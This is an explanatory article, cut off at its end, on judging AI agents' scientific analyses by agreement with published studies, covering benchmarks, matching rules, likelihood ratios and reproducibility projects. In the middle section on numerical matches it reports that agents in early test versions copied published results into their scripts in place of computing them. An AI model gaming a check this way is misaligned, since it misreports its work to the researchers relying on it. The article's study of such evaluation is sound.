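# Agreement with published studies as a test of AI-generated scientific analysis

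## What the test compares, and who relies on it

A common way to decide whether to trust an AI system's analysis of scientific data is to compare its findings with published studies. If a finding matches an earlier study's, people take the match as evidence that the system analysed the data soundly. Companies use this comparison to support claims about their products, researchers build benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) on it, and some AI systems apply it to their own findings.

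Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that plan steps, write and run code, and read the results with little or no human help. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner, Kishony and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, data-to-paper, built around the ChatGPT models of the time. The researchers gave it the data and research goal from a published study of a neonatal intensive care unit that had changed its treatment policy, and ran it ten times. Each run produced a complete paper. All ten repeated the analysis correctly, and eight reached the study's overall conclusions, including its negative findings. The study had appeared after the models' training data ended in September 2021, so the researchers argued that the models could not have just retrieved the answer. Data-to-paper's technology is now outdated, but makers of agents still argue in much the same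 way.

### Matches, reproductions and replications

Suppose the neonatal study had reported that the new policy cut the share of newborns who received a certain treatment by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 5 points (these figures are invented). This is the reference result, the published finding with which the test compares the agent's finding. The agent analyses the same hospital records and finds a cut of 13 points. The question is whether that counts as a match.

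Whether two results match depends on the rule used to compare them. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, used three rules when they had agents recompute the tables of 48 social-science papers. The loosest requires only that the signs match, and here the agent passes because both figures show a cut. Another allows a difference of up to 1.96 times the original standard error, and the agent passes again because the 7-point difference is 1.4 standard errors. The last rule grades the percentage difference. The agent is 35% off and gets a C, while an A requires it to be within 2%.

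The tolerance is the largest difference that still counts as a match, and anyone who reports a match rate should state it. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, the three agents with the best sign agreement got the direction right about 85–91% of the time. The baseline for comparison is about 50%, the share of signs a coin toss would get right. If two studies measure an outcome on different scales, one has to compare standardised effect sizes, such as Cohen's d, which gives the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

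What the two analyses have in common also matters. The terms below closely follow the framework that Kohler and colleagues take from the economists Anna Dreber and Magnus Johannesson.

| Term | Data | Method | In the neonatal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | The agent reruns the study's code on the same records, or rewrites the code from the published description |
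| Robustness reanalysis | Original | Other defensible methods | The agent also adjusts for birth weight, which the study had left out |
| Replication | New | Same or similar | The agent tests the same policy change on records from another hospital |

Real cases do not always fit one row. In data-to-paper, the agent had the study's data and goal but chose its own statistical methods. Some runs used the study's methods and others used valid alternatives, so the eight agreeing papers mix reproduction and robustness reanalysis. None of them is a replication, because they all used the study's data. They could all agree with the study even if the policy would have no such effect at any other hospital.

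### Three claims that pass for the same evidence

The most modest claim is that an agent recovered a known result from the original data, which is meant to prove that it can carry out an analysis correctly. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) have their system repeat a paper's calculations to check whether it has understood the code. Only then does the system try to speed up or extend the calculations.

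A bolder claim is that the agent reached a finding that researchers had made but not yet published. If no text about the finding existed, the model cannot have learned it from its training data, so the match is meant to prove that the agent can make discoveries. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim for an agent of the same name from Edison Scientific. The agent was given unpublished measurements of metabolites (small molecules) in the brains of mice, and some of the mice had entered a cold, torpor-like state that protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and the scientists who collected the data had favoured the same explanation. Nine of the top fifteen metabolites on the agent's list also appeared in the original analysis, and the estimated changes in the top fifteen agreed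 almost perfectly (R² = 0.998).

Kosmos and the published study computed the changes from the same measurements, so the near-perfect fit mostly shows that Kosmos did the arithmetic properly. The overlap of nine in fifteen and the shared explanation involved more choices, so they are stronger evidence for the claim.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model had access to a finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) describes a dispute over a breakthrough that Anthropic credited to its model Claude. A scientist at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work.

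An agent's own report may also say that a result is "consistent with previous studies". This is meant to show that the one finding is plausible, and it bears on the agent's skill only indirectly. Kosmos did something similar in the mouse study. Partway through, its literature search found papers reporting that nucleotide recycling saves energy during cooling and lack of oxygen, and Mitchener and colleagues write that this reinforced the emerging hypothesis. But the agent searched for support after it already had a hypothesis, and nobody had fixed a reference result or a matching rule in advance.

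There is some evidence on how far to trust such sentences. Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The experts upheld 85.5% of the statements that came from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted the two. A claim of consistency with earlier work joins an analysis to the literature, so it probably belongs in the weakest group. (The experts could uphold a statement by finding support for it in the literature, which means that these accuracy figures themselves rest partly on agreement with published studies.)

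### How FIRE-Bench turns papers into tasks

A benchmark makes the comparison many times under fixed rules. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *FIRE-Bench* from research on how language models behave and let the agents design their own experiments.

They began with papers from leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. A keyword search and an automatic classifier narrowed these to about 50, and two authors reviewed those by hand and kept 30. Each paper had to use public data and models, run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and report a specific finding in a figure or table. Another ten came from computer vision and the study of neural networks.

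A language model then broke each paper down into a tree, with the broadest question at the root, narrower questions below it and single experiments at the tips. Wang and colleagues picked the experiment behind a main result and moved one level up. The agent receives the question at that level, along with the datasets, the models it may query and the measure to use, but not the original design or conclusion. In one task, taken from *Lost in the Middle*, the agent must find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant passage appears in a long input. *Lost in the Middle* reported a U-shaped pattern, with accuracy highest when the passage comes at the start or the end and lowest when it is in the middle. Since the agent runs new experiments, a match is closer to replication than to reproduction, even when the agent uses the paper's own test questions.

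For scoring, another language model splits both the agent's conclusion and the paper's finding into single claims and judges which of them agree. Precision is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports. Recall, which in this statistical sense has nothing to do with a model's memory, is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The final score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

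If an agent makes four claims, and the two that are right cover two of the paper's three claims, then precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 57 out of 100.

Wang and colleagues compared this procedure with human judgement and report good agreement (an F1 of 0.89). According to their appendix, though, people checked how the model splits a text into claims, not how it decides whether two claims match. In one slightly worrying example there, an agent had found that accuracy recovers slightly when the passage comes last, which is one arm of the U. The automatic splitter dropped this observation and produced a recommendation to put key content first, and the annotators accepted the two as the same claim.

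Wang and colleagues ran four agents, mostly in August 2025, three times on each task:

| Agent | Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | GPT-5 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands (open source) | GPT-5 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands (open source) | o4-mini | 31.9 |

Newer models have long since replaced these, so the pattern of failure is more useful than the ranking. Scores varied widely between runs. On one task Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, as two perfect runs and one zero would produce. Agents did well when the question largely determined the experiment. For example, Codex scored 91.7 on *Lost in the Middle*. On the project's website, Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute 73.6% of errors to planning and only 3.0% to writing the code.

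The clearest planning failure was on a study of racial bias in a model's medical predictions. The human researchers had removed every sign of race from the patient notes, added back a single race label, and compared the predictions. No agent averaged above 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero in every run. Wang and colleagues explain that the agents added labels to notes that still contained other hints of race. But their appendix includes a conclusion from one agent that said it had removed those hints and found no significant difference between groups. Only 182 of its 500 responses were usable, so this is weak evidence against the published finding. Still, a run like that would lose marks for its different result even if it had removed the hints.

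Such cases may be uncommon. Wang and colleagues classed between 4.5% and 10.9% of the agents' unmatched claims as plausible alternatives, depending on the agent. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or did not address the question. But counting a contradiction as an error assumes that the paper is right.

The papers are public, so a model's training data might also contain the reference results or text about them, which is called contamination. Wang and colleagues checked for it using each model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing published is in its training data. If contamination raised scores, agents should score higher on papers from before the cutoff than on equally difficult papers from after it. The table gives the average F1 for papers published before and after the cutoff.

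| Agent | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 58.9 → 42.1 | 31.9 → 33.6 | 15.4 → 24.8 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 62.3 → 61.6 | 44.5 → 23.1 | 22.6 → 31.0 |

Three of the six scores fall after the cutoff and three rise. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but say this does not prove there is none. That seems right, since each average is based on one to eight papers. The check also leaves out Claude Code and Codex, the two agents that scored highest.

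### The case for the test

The alternatives are not obviously better. Confirming a truly new finding may take laboratory work or a large human study, and asking a language model to grade an agent's papers raises the question of whether the grader is reliable. Published results already exist, and comparing against them is cheap. The agents in FIRE-Bench cost on average between 15 and 84 cents per task. The comparison can also be run at scale. Schwartz and colleagues ran their workflow on 4,452 replication packages (the data and code that accompany an article) from five leading economics journals, while many earlier large studies of reproducibility covered dozens or hundreds of articles.

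Experts also tend to accept published results as the standard, because these have usually passed peer review. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used had also passed a separate check by the Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to reproduce social-science papers. Experts' acceptance helps to explain why this kind of test has spread across fields. The AstaBench suite from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, includes a test of how well models reproduce published findings in social science, biology and history. *HeurekaBench* checks answers about single-cell data against the source studies, and *ReplicationBench* (2025) does something similar with whole astrophysics papers.

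The test can also distinguish a strong agent from a weak one. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4% of the 221 tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Part of the gap had little to do with statistics, since Codex often failed to install missing software or repair file paths, and it produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks. Even excluding those tasks, it got only 75.5% right. Alizadeh and colleagues call reproduction a "minimal but necessary benchmark", and it should not be treated as much more than that.

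The strength of a match as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a match is if the analysis is sound than if it is not. A failure to match is often easier to interpret. A competent analyst will nearly always recover a simple, well-documented result, so an agent that misses one has a real problem. Ifargan and colleagues found the limits of data-to-paper this way, by asking it to repeat a study that compared machine-learning models with simple formulas for predicting how deep a breathing tube should go in a child. With the study's full goal, 90% of its papers contained errors. The rate fell to 10–20% when they asked it to compare fewer models.

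The condition about documentation matters because Kohler and colleagues traced most of their agents' errors to papers that did not fully describe their methods, and a failure to match such a paper is hardly the agent's fault. Alizadeh and colleagues guarded against a related problem by keeping only results that were identical in three manual runs of the original code, except for a few tasks they knew to be impossible.

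## Working out what a match is worth

Suppose sound analyses match a reference result 90% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. A sound analysis is then three times as likely to match as an unsound one, so a match has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds of soundness before the match by this ratio gives the odds after it. A reader who gave the analysis a 50% chance of being sound starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

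The hard part is estimating the two percentages. It is easiest to see how for a question that has only two answers.

### A yes-or-no verdict

Take the question whether a treatment helped patients. Four chances decide how often an analysis gives the same answer as the published study:

- r is the chance that the reference result is right.
- a is the chance that a sound analyst, working only from the data, is right.
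- m is the chance that an unsound analysis repeats a published answer that the model already knows.
- g is the chance that an unsound analysis matches by guessing when it does not repeat a known answer.

A sound analyst can match in two ways. Both the analyst and the reference may be right, which has probability ra, or both may be wrong, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − a). Two wrong answers always agree here because there is only one wrong answer to give. An unsound analysis matches whenever it repeats the published answer, and otherwise it matches with probability g. So

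Likelihood ratio = [ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)] / [m + (1 − m)g]

If r is 0.8 and a is 0.9, a sound analyst matches with probability 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. These inputs, like the others in the table, are illustrative rather than measured. The last column shows a reader's probability after a match, starting from 50%.

| m | g | Chance that an unsound analysis matches | Likelihood ratio | Chance of soundness after a match |
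|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 46% |

A match is weak evidence even in the best case. A sound analyst can match the published study at most 100% of the time, and a coin toss would match it half the time, so the ratio of the two rates cannot exceed 2.

In the bottom row, a match is slight evidence against soundness. Guesses can match 80% of the time if, for instance, most papers report that the treatment worked and the model usually gives that answer too. Because published answers are sometimes wrong, a sound analyst will sometimes disagree with them, and will do so more often than a model that nearly always answers that the treatment worked.

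If several claims were independent tests, one could multiply their ratios. Ten matches worth 1.48 each would come to about 50, and ten worth 1.14 each to just under 4. In practice, the same weakness probably affects many of a model's answers, so multiplying exaggerates the evidence. A perfect record is also a little suspicious, because an analyst who matches 74% of the time will match on all ten claims only about 5% of the time, while an unsound analysis with a match rate of 86% will do so 22% of the time.

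The formula also assumes that errors in the analysis and the reference are independent. If both are based on the same faulty records, they will tend to contain the same mistake and will match more often than the formula predicts.

### Why a mismatch can tell more than a match

A mismatch has its own likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a sound analysis fails to match divided by the chance that an unsound one fails to match. For the top row of the table, this is 0.26 / 0.50, or 0.52, so a mismatch roughly halves the odds that the analysis is sound.

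For a simple, well-documented result, with r at 0.99 and a at 0.98, a sound analyst matches 97% of the time. If m is 0.3 and g is 0.5, an unsound analyst would also match 65% of the time, so a match has a ratio of only 1.5. A mismatch divides the odds of soundness by about 12, because a sound analyst fails to match only 3% of the time, against 35% for an unsound one.

This depends on the reference being very reliable. With the inputs in the bottom row of the table, a sound analyst fails to match 26% of the time and an unsound one only 14%, so a mismatch is evidence of soundness. I would not rely on that result, though, because m and g describe an analysis that drifts towards the expected answer. Code with random errors also produces mismatches, and those should not count in its favour.

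### Numerical matches

A matching number is much harder to reach by luck than a matching verdict. Suppose a sound analyst lands within the tolerance 45% of the time and an unsound one only 5% of the time (again, illustrative figures). The likelihood ratio is 9, so a match raises a reader's confidence that the analyst is sound from 50% to 90%.

A known answer removes most of this advantage, because a copied number matches perfectly. If the chance of copying, m, is 0.3, an unsound analysis matches with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and the ratio falls from 9 to about 1.3. Even a 5% chance of copying roughly halves the ratio, to 4.6. A numerical mismatch is weak evidence whether or not the answer was known, because sound analysts' results fall outside the tolerance more often than within it.

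In early versions of their system, Kohler and colleagues let the agents see the published results, and the agents often copied them. The researchers then blanked out every number in the tables, kept the paper and its code out of the agents' reach, and scanned the finished scripts for results that the agents had typed in instead of computing.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows how much the information given to an agent can matter. The researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce two tables from a 2014 study by Brady and Finnigan, with five levels of access to the original materials. An exact match required the same significance marker, odds ratio and z-score to three decimals. Codex matched 1.1% of estimates from the methods alone and 39.4% when it had the statistical model and the published results. Knowing the model may explain some of the rise, but Claude Code averaged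 below 1% at every level that didn't include the original code. Both agents matched every estimate when they had the code.

The same runs that failed almost completely on the previous measure mostly succeeded when judged on sign and significance. Given only the methods, Claude Code agreed with the study 68.6% of the time and Codex 77.8%.

### Measures of agreement

Four common measures of agreement between two results are whether the effects have the same direction, whether both are statistically significant, whether they differ by no more than a set tolerance, and whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose a published study reports d = 0.40 with an interval from 0.11 to 0.69. The table shows four invented results that an agent might report.

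| Agent's d | 95% interval | Same direction | Both significant | Within 0.05 | Intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | −0.07 to 0.91 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.54 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.75 to 1.15 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| −0.02 | −0.31 to 0.27 | No | No | No | Yes |

The estimate of 0.42 is almost the same as the published one, but it fails the significance criterion because its interval is wide enough to include zero. The estimate of 0.95 passes that criterion although it is more than twice the published effect. An estimate of almost zero passes the overlap criterion. Wide intervals overlap with nearly anything, so imprecise analyses pass the overlap criterion more easily.

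Rules built on the standard error are also generous for a reproduction, where both analyses use the same data. A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. Two analyses of the same records share a sample, so any difference between them must come from the analysts' choices or mistakes. The best agent in the study by Kohler and colleagues met a tolerance of 1.96 standard errors for over 80% of coefficients, while the strongest models reproduced a little over 40% exactly after rounding.

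An agent's results can also differ from one run to the next. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers, 25–32% of the paired coefficients from different runs were more than 1.96 standard errors apart. The grades for whole tables varied less, and over 80% changed by one step or less.

The fifth measure, correlation, can only be calculated across a set of studies. It shows whether the agent reports larger effects where the published effects are larger, but not how close its estimates are to the published ones. If the published effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the agent doubles every one, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though no estimate is within 0.05 of the published effect. The correlation can also be −1 when every estimate is within 0.05, as happens if the published effects are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 and the agent reports them in reverse order.

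Real data show the same spread. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated the studies behind 164 papers with independent data and judged the outcomes by thirteen yes-or-no measures. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure. The highest rate came from a measure that pools the original evidence with the new, so the original result counts towards its own confirmation. Part of the range arises because some measures could not be used on every study. But measures often disagreed even on the same studies, with a median correlation of 0.51 between pairs of measures.

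Anyone who runs a comparison should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results. Checking whether the results agree in direction suits a question about whether something helps or harms, while checking whether they agree within a set tolerance suits a question about how much. Agreement within a tolerance is also less likely to happen by chance.

### How often competent people match

One can estimate the top of the formula by asking competent people to do the same analysis and counting how often they match. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this for 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They gave one claim from each study, with the original data, to at least five researchers who worked separately. They collected 504 reanalyses from 457 people.

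Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the effect sizes fell within 0.05 of the original d, and 57% fell within 0.20. Every reanalyst supported the original claim in just 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80.

The 74% happens to equal the illustrative figure for a sound analyst's verdict. For a numerical match, the measured 34% is lower than the 45% assumed earlier. With m at 0.3 and lucky matches at 5%, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.34 / 0.335, or about 1, so a numerical match would be almost no evidence that the analysis is sound.

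These human figures are only a rough guide to how often a sound analysis agrees with the original. The reanalysts had the original papers, which may have led them to choose methods closer to the published one. Aczel and colleagues also point out that some may have wanted to find something new. Incompetence seems a less likely explanation for the disagreement, since reanalysts who gave their own statistical expertise a high rating disagreed with the original about as often as the rest.

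### A test on 180 published studies

Holtdirk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reproducibility Assessments in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, gave a language model much the same task. Their first version covered 76 studies, and the expanded one covers 180, including 84 that Aczel's volunteers had already reanalysed. All the studies come from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of published claims.

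Trained scientists stated one claim from each study in plain language, for example that one condition increased an outcome relative to another. The agent received the claim, the data and the paper, but not the authors' code. It had to choose one defensible analysis, write and run the code, and submit a test statistic and a conclusion. It was instructed not to copy any statistic from the paper.

The main model was Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1. Each model analysed each study five times. Holtdirk and colleagues averaged the five effect sizes, converted to Cohen's d, and took the majority verdict as the conclusion. These are the main results for Claude Opus 4.7:

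| Analyst | Studies | Same conclusion | Within 0.05 of the original d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All with a usable effect size (169) | 80% | 24% |
| Model | Those with human reanalyses | 95% | 40% |
| Human reanalysts | Those with human reanalyses | 83% | 28% |

The percentages exclude 11 studies for which the model produced no usable effect size. Counting them as failures would lower the overall rates to about 75% and 23%.

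The two rows for the model also imply that it matched the published results less often in the 87 studies that no human had reanalysed than in the 82 that humans had. For its overall rates across all 169 studies to be 80% and 24%, it must have reached the same conclusion in only about 66% of those 87, and the same effect size in about 9%. So the comparison with humans covers only the group of studies on which the model did better. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because Aczel and colleagues used only papers that had not failed an earlier attempt to reproduce the result by the original method.

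On that subset the model matched the published papers more often than people did, but the correlations suggest that this may not mean it was the better analyst. The model's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the original ones but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' estimates. If the model and the humans had both been getting closer to a true value in the data, we would expect their estimates to agree more than that. Holtdirk and colleagues urge caution about the correlations because the subset is small, but they suggest that the human reanalysts felt free to choose their own specifications, while the model may have kept to a narrower range of analyses closer to the published result. The model had been instructed to let the paper's methods section guide its choices, which fits this explanation.

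The researchers also tried to push the model towards or away from agreement. In one version of the prompt they asked for a supportive analyst who expected the claim to hold up, and in another they asked for a sceptic.

| Prompt | Same conclusion | Within 0.05 of the original d |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 24% |
| Supportive | 82% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 77% | 28% |

The conclusions moved only slightly in the expected direction, and Holtdirk and colleagues see no clear evidence of an effect. This is mildly reassuring, but the conclusions could still lean towards the published answer under all three prompts.

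Holtdirk and colleagues recommend the method as a first screening tool but do not think it can replace expert judgement. They warn that converting different statistics to Cohen's d loses precision, that authors might learn to write papers that pass automated checks, and that researchers could use the same tools to search for an analysis that gives the result they want. In a separate memory test, the model recalled no effect sizes close to the published ones, but they accept that having seen a paper before could still help it in subtler ways.

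### What a constant answer would score

How a comparison records its answers can affect what its match rate shows. In the study by Holtdirk and colleagues, the agent chose from three options: the same conclusion as the original study, no effect or an inconclusive result, and the opposite effect. A program that always picked the first option would score 100% without opening the data.

A program that supported every claim would score higher than the model's 95% and the humans' 83%, so the rate of agreement on conclusions cannot show that the model is skilled. In the formula, g equals 1 for such a program, and the likelihood ratio of a match cannot rise above 1. The model did not behave like this program, since it declined to support about a fifth of the claims, but the match rate cannot show whether it declined the right ones.

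Rewording the options would not have solved the problem. Every claim that Aczel and colleagues selected rested on a single statistically significant result in a stated direction, so "supported" is always the published answer. Drawing claims more widely only partly solves it. When Tyner and colleagues gathered all the eligible claims from a sample of 200 papers, 89.6% were significant, so always answering "significant" would score about 90%.

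A fair comparison needs a good number of claims for which the published answer is no, and it should report the score from always giving the same answer beside the model's score. Kohler and colleagues report that always guessing a positive coefficient would get 68% of the signs right in their papers, so the 50% expected from a coin toss is too low a baseline. Their agents scored between 75% and 91%. Measured as a share of the distance from 68% to 100%, the weakest agent covered 22% and the best 72%, a much larger difference than in the raw scores.

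Matching the effect sizes in the study by Holtdirk and colleagues is better evidence of skill, because guessing the same number every time would not come close to all the originals. But a fixed margin is looser for small effects. A margin of 0.05 is half of an effect of 0.10 and a twentieth of an effect of 1.00. The model came within the margin for 29% of original effects below 0.2 and 33% of those between 0.2 and 0.5, but for only about 15% of larger ones.

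The sign rule can also turn a disagreement about direction into a match. Following Aczel and colleagues, the researchers recorded every original effect as positive and made a new effect negative only if the analyst had concluded that the effect was the opposite of the published one. The rule is there because some test statistics have no sign. Suppose the original d is 0.10 and the agent finds −0.08, which is not significant, so it calls the result inconclusive. The rule changes the −0.08 to +0.08, and the pair counts as a numerical match with a gap of 0.02, although the real gap is 0.18.

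### Whether the model could read the answer

Holtdirk and colleagues tested how much the model relied on the paper by giving it the full paper, the paper without its methods, or only the abstract. The results hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the model mainly follows the claim and the structure of the data, and that once it has found one plausible way to connect them, further detail makes little difference.

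But none of these conditions hid the published conclusion. The full paper contained it, and so did the version without methods, which kept the results and discussion. Abstracts usually state the main finding too. Even without an abstract, the model could read the direction of the effect in the claim itself, which the prompt described as directional. The experiment shows that the model could do without the methods section. Testing whether it could reach the conclusion on its own would require giving it the data and a neutral question, such as whether the condition changed the outcome and in which direction.

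The model probably did not copy many numbers. If it had, far more than 24% of its effect sizes would have been close to the originals, and the abstract-only condition should have noticeably reduced the matches. A study's conclusion can more easily influence an analysis without any copying. An analyst who knows which way the effect should go can write genuine code and stop at the first analysis that shows it.

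Alizadeh and colleagues also found that giving their agents the paper's PDF along with the data and code improved performance modestly, but that the PDF biased the agents on tasks where reproduction was impossible.

### Evidence that helped to build the theory

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism, the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it.

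The philosopher John Worrall argued that what matters is whether evidence was used to build a theory, not whether it was known before the theory. Philosophers call evidence that wasn't used this way "use-novel". Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and it still counts as strong support for the theory. A creationist who says that God created the rocks with exactly the fossils we find in them gains no support from the fossils, because the creationist needed them to write the theory.

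The same distinction applies to an AI system's analysis. A published result can be a fair test even if it is years old and in the model's training data, as long as it played no part in the analysis. If the agent read the result first and chose its method to match it, the result is a poor test, even if it was published last week.

Clark Glymour raised a related difficulty in a 1980 essay, *Why I am not a Bayesian*. On the Bayesian account, evidence supports a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. But once people know a fact for certain, its probability is 1, and it can no longer raise the probability of any hypothesis. Taken literally, this would mean that Mercury's orbit gave no support to general relativity, because the orbit was known before the theory. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that standard Bayesian theory has a straightforward answer. One common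 reply is to ask how probable the fact would have been, under each hypothesis, to someone who did not yet know it. For an AI analysis, that means estimating how often the model would have matched the reference result without having seen it.

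## Checking that the published result is a sound reference

How informative a match or mismatch is depends partly on r, the chance that the reference result is right. Nobody can look up r for a single paper, but several large projects have measured how often published results hold up. Their findings help explain why a correct analysis may disagree with a paper. The original researchers may have made a mistake, or a chance result may have been published because it was striking. Even if nobody made a mistake, researchers may reach different answers from the same data because they made different but reasonable choices.

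### What the SCORE studies measured

Much of the evidence on the social and behavioural sciences comes from SCORE, a DARPA-funded programme that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). In April 2026, *Nature* published together three SCORE studies of papers from 2009 to 2018. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original analysis on the original data. The other two studies are the reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues and the replications by Tyner and colleagues.

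| Study | Question | Papers tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miske and colleagues | Do the published numbers follow from the data and method? (reproduction) | 143 | 53.6% reproduced precisely, 73.5% at least approximately |
| Aczel and colleagues | Do other defensible methods give the same answer? (robustness reanalysis) | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion, 34% came within 0.05 of the original d |
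| Tyner and colleagues | Does the effect appear in other data? (replication) | 164 | 49.3% gave a significant result with the original pattern |

A paper can pass one of these tests and fail another. If researchers happen to recruit an unusual group of volunteers, their numbers may reproduce exactly while their finding fails to replicate. The best guide to r is therefore the reproduction rate when the agent repeats a paper's method on the paper's data, and the replication rate when it tests the claim on new data. Multiplying the three rates would not give the share of papers that pass all three tests, because the teams tested different samples of papers.

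Of the individual reanalyses, 57% came within 0.20 of the original d, but every reanalysis came that close in only 23% of the studies. The New York Times (2026) mixed up these figures when it reported that all five teams got roughly the original result in about 57% of cases.

### Mistakes in the original analysis

Miske and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. Data were available for 144 papers, and the team obtained source data for another 38. It assessed 143 of these 182 datasets. A claim counted as precisely reproducible if every statistic, such as the sample size, coefficient and p-value, matched the published value. It counted as approximately reproducible if every statistic was within 15% of the original and p-values differed by no more than 0.05.

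The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones, breaks the results down by the materials that the team had:

| Materials | Papers (approximate) | Precisely reproduced | At least approximately reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only | 22 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data, from which the team rebuilt the dataset | 40 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

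Many AI tests give the agent the data and a description of the method but no code. People who worked from the same materials reproduced 43% of papers precisely. That figure comes from only about 22 papers, but it is a more realistic target for an agent than 100%.

A reproduction can fail even when the published number is correct, because the paper may have left out a step. The most suspicious cases are the 12% of papers that did not reproduce even approximately when the team had both data and code. Possible causes include coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping.

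A result can be reproducible and still be wrong, because a program with an error can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, Brodeur, Mikola and Cook (2024) report on 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Over 85% of the results were fully reproducible, but the researchers found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages. The journals all enforced data-sharing rules, and Brodeur and co-authors (2026) accept in the published version that their reproducibility rate may be an upper bound.

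*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) cites a famous case that involved both a mistake and a disagreement over method. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported average growth of −0.1% a year in countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Herndon, Ash and Pollin later went through the same spreadsheet and got 2.2%. A formula had left out five countries, but most of the gap came from which years to include and how to weight each country. Reinhart and Rogoff defended their weighting. An agent that had used all the countries and years would have failed to match a very influential paper.

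### How to read a count of discrepancies

Schwartz and colleagues ran a workflow on 4,452 economics replication packages, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%). This percentage is not a usable estimate of how often a reference result is wrong. It does not show how large the discrepancies are or how many would change a conclusion, and some may come from the workflow misreading the code. It also counts discrepancies in appendices, and Schwartz and colleagues say that the computing for appendices is less complete than for the articles themselves. They also say that the workflow does not aim to evaluate articles.

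A smaller exercise did separate serious errors from the rest. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report by The Economist, which worked with the research-verification firm Refine. Several AI models and a human reviewer checked 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. They flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

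Some flags are wrong. A widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few that concerned papers he knew. The first flag disputed a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and he objected that Claude's correction relied on a single calibration that the field generally avoids. An expert should therefore check a flag before anyone blames the paper, although a few cases cannot show how many of the 872 are false.

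Schwartz and colleagues also tested how sensitive 1,908 articles were to removing small amounts of data, which bears more directly on numerical mismatches. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Estimates close to zero can easily change that much, so many of these changes may not matter. Still, an agent that drops one more record than the original authors did could get some numbers that are far from the published ones, even if its code is otherwise identical.

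### Selective publication

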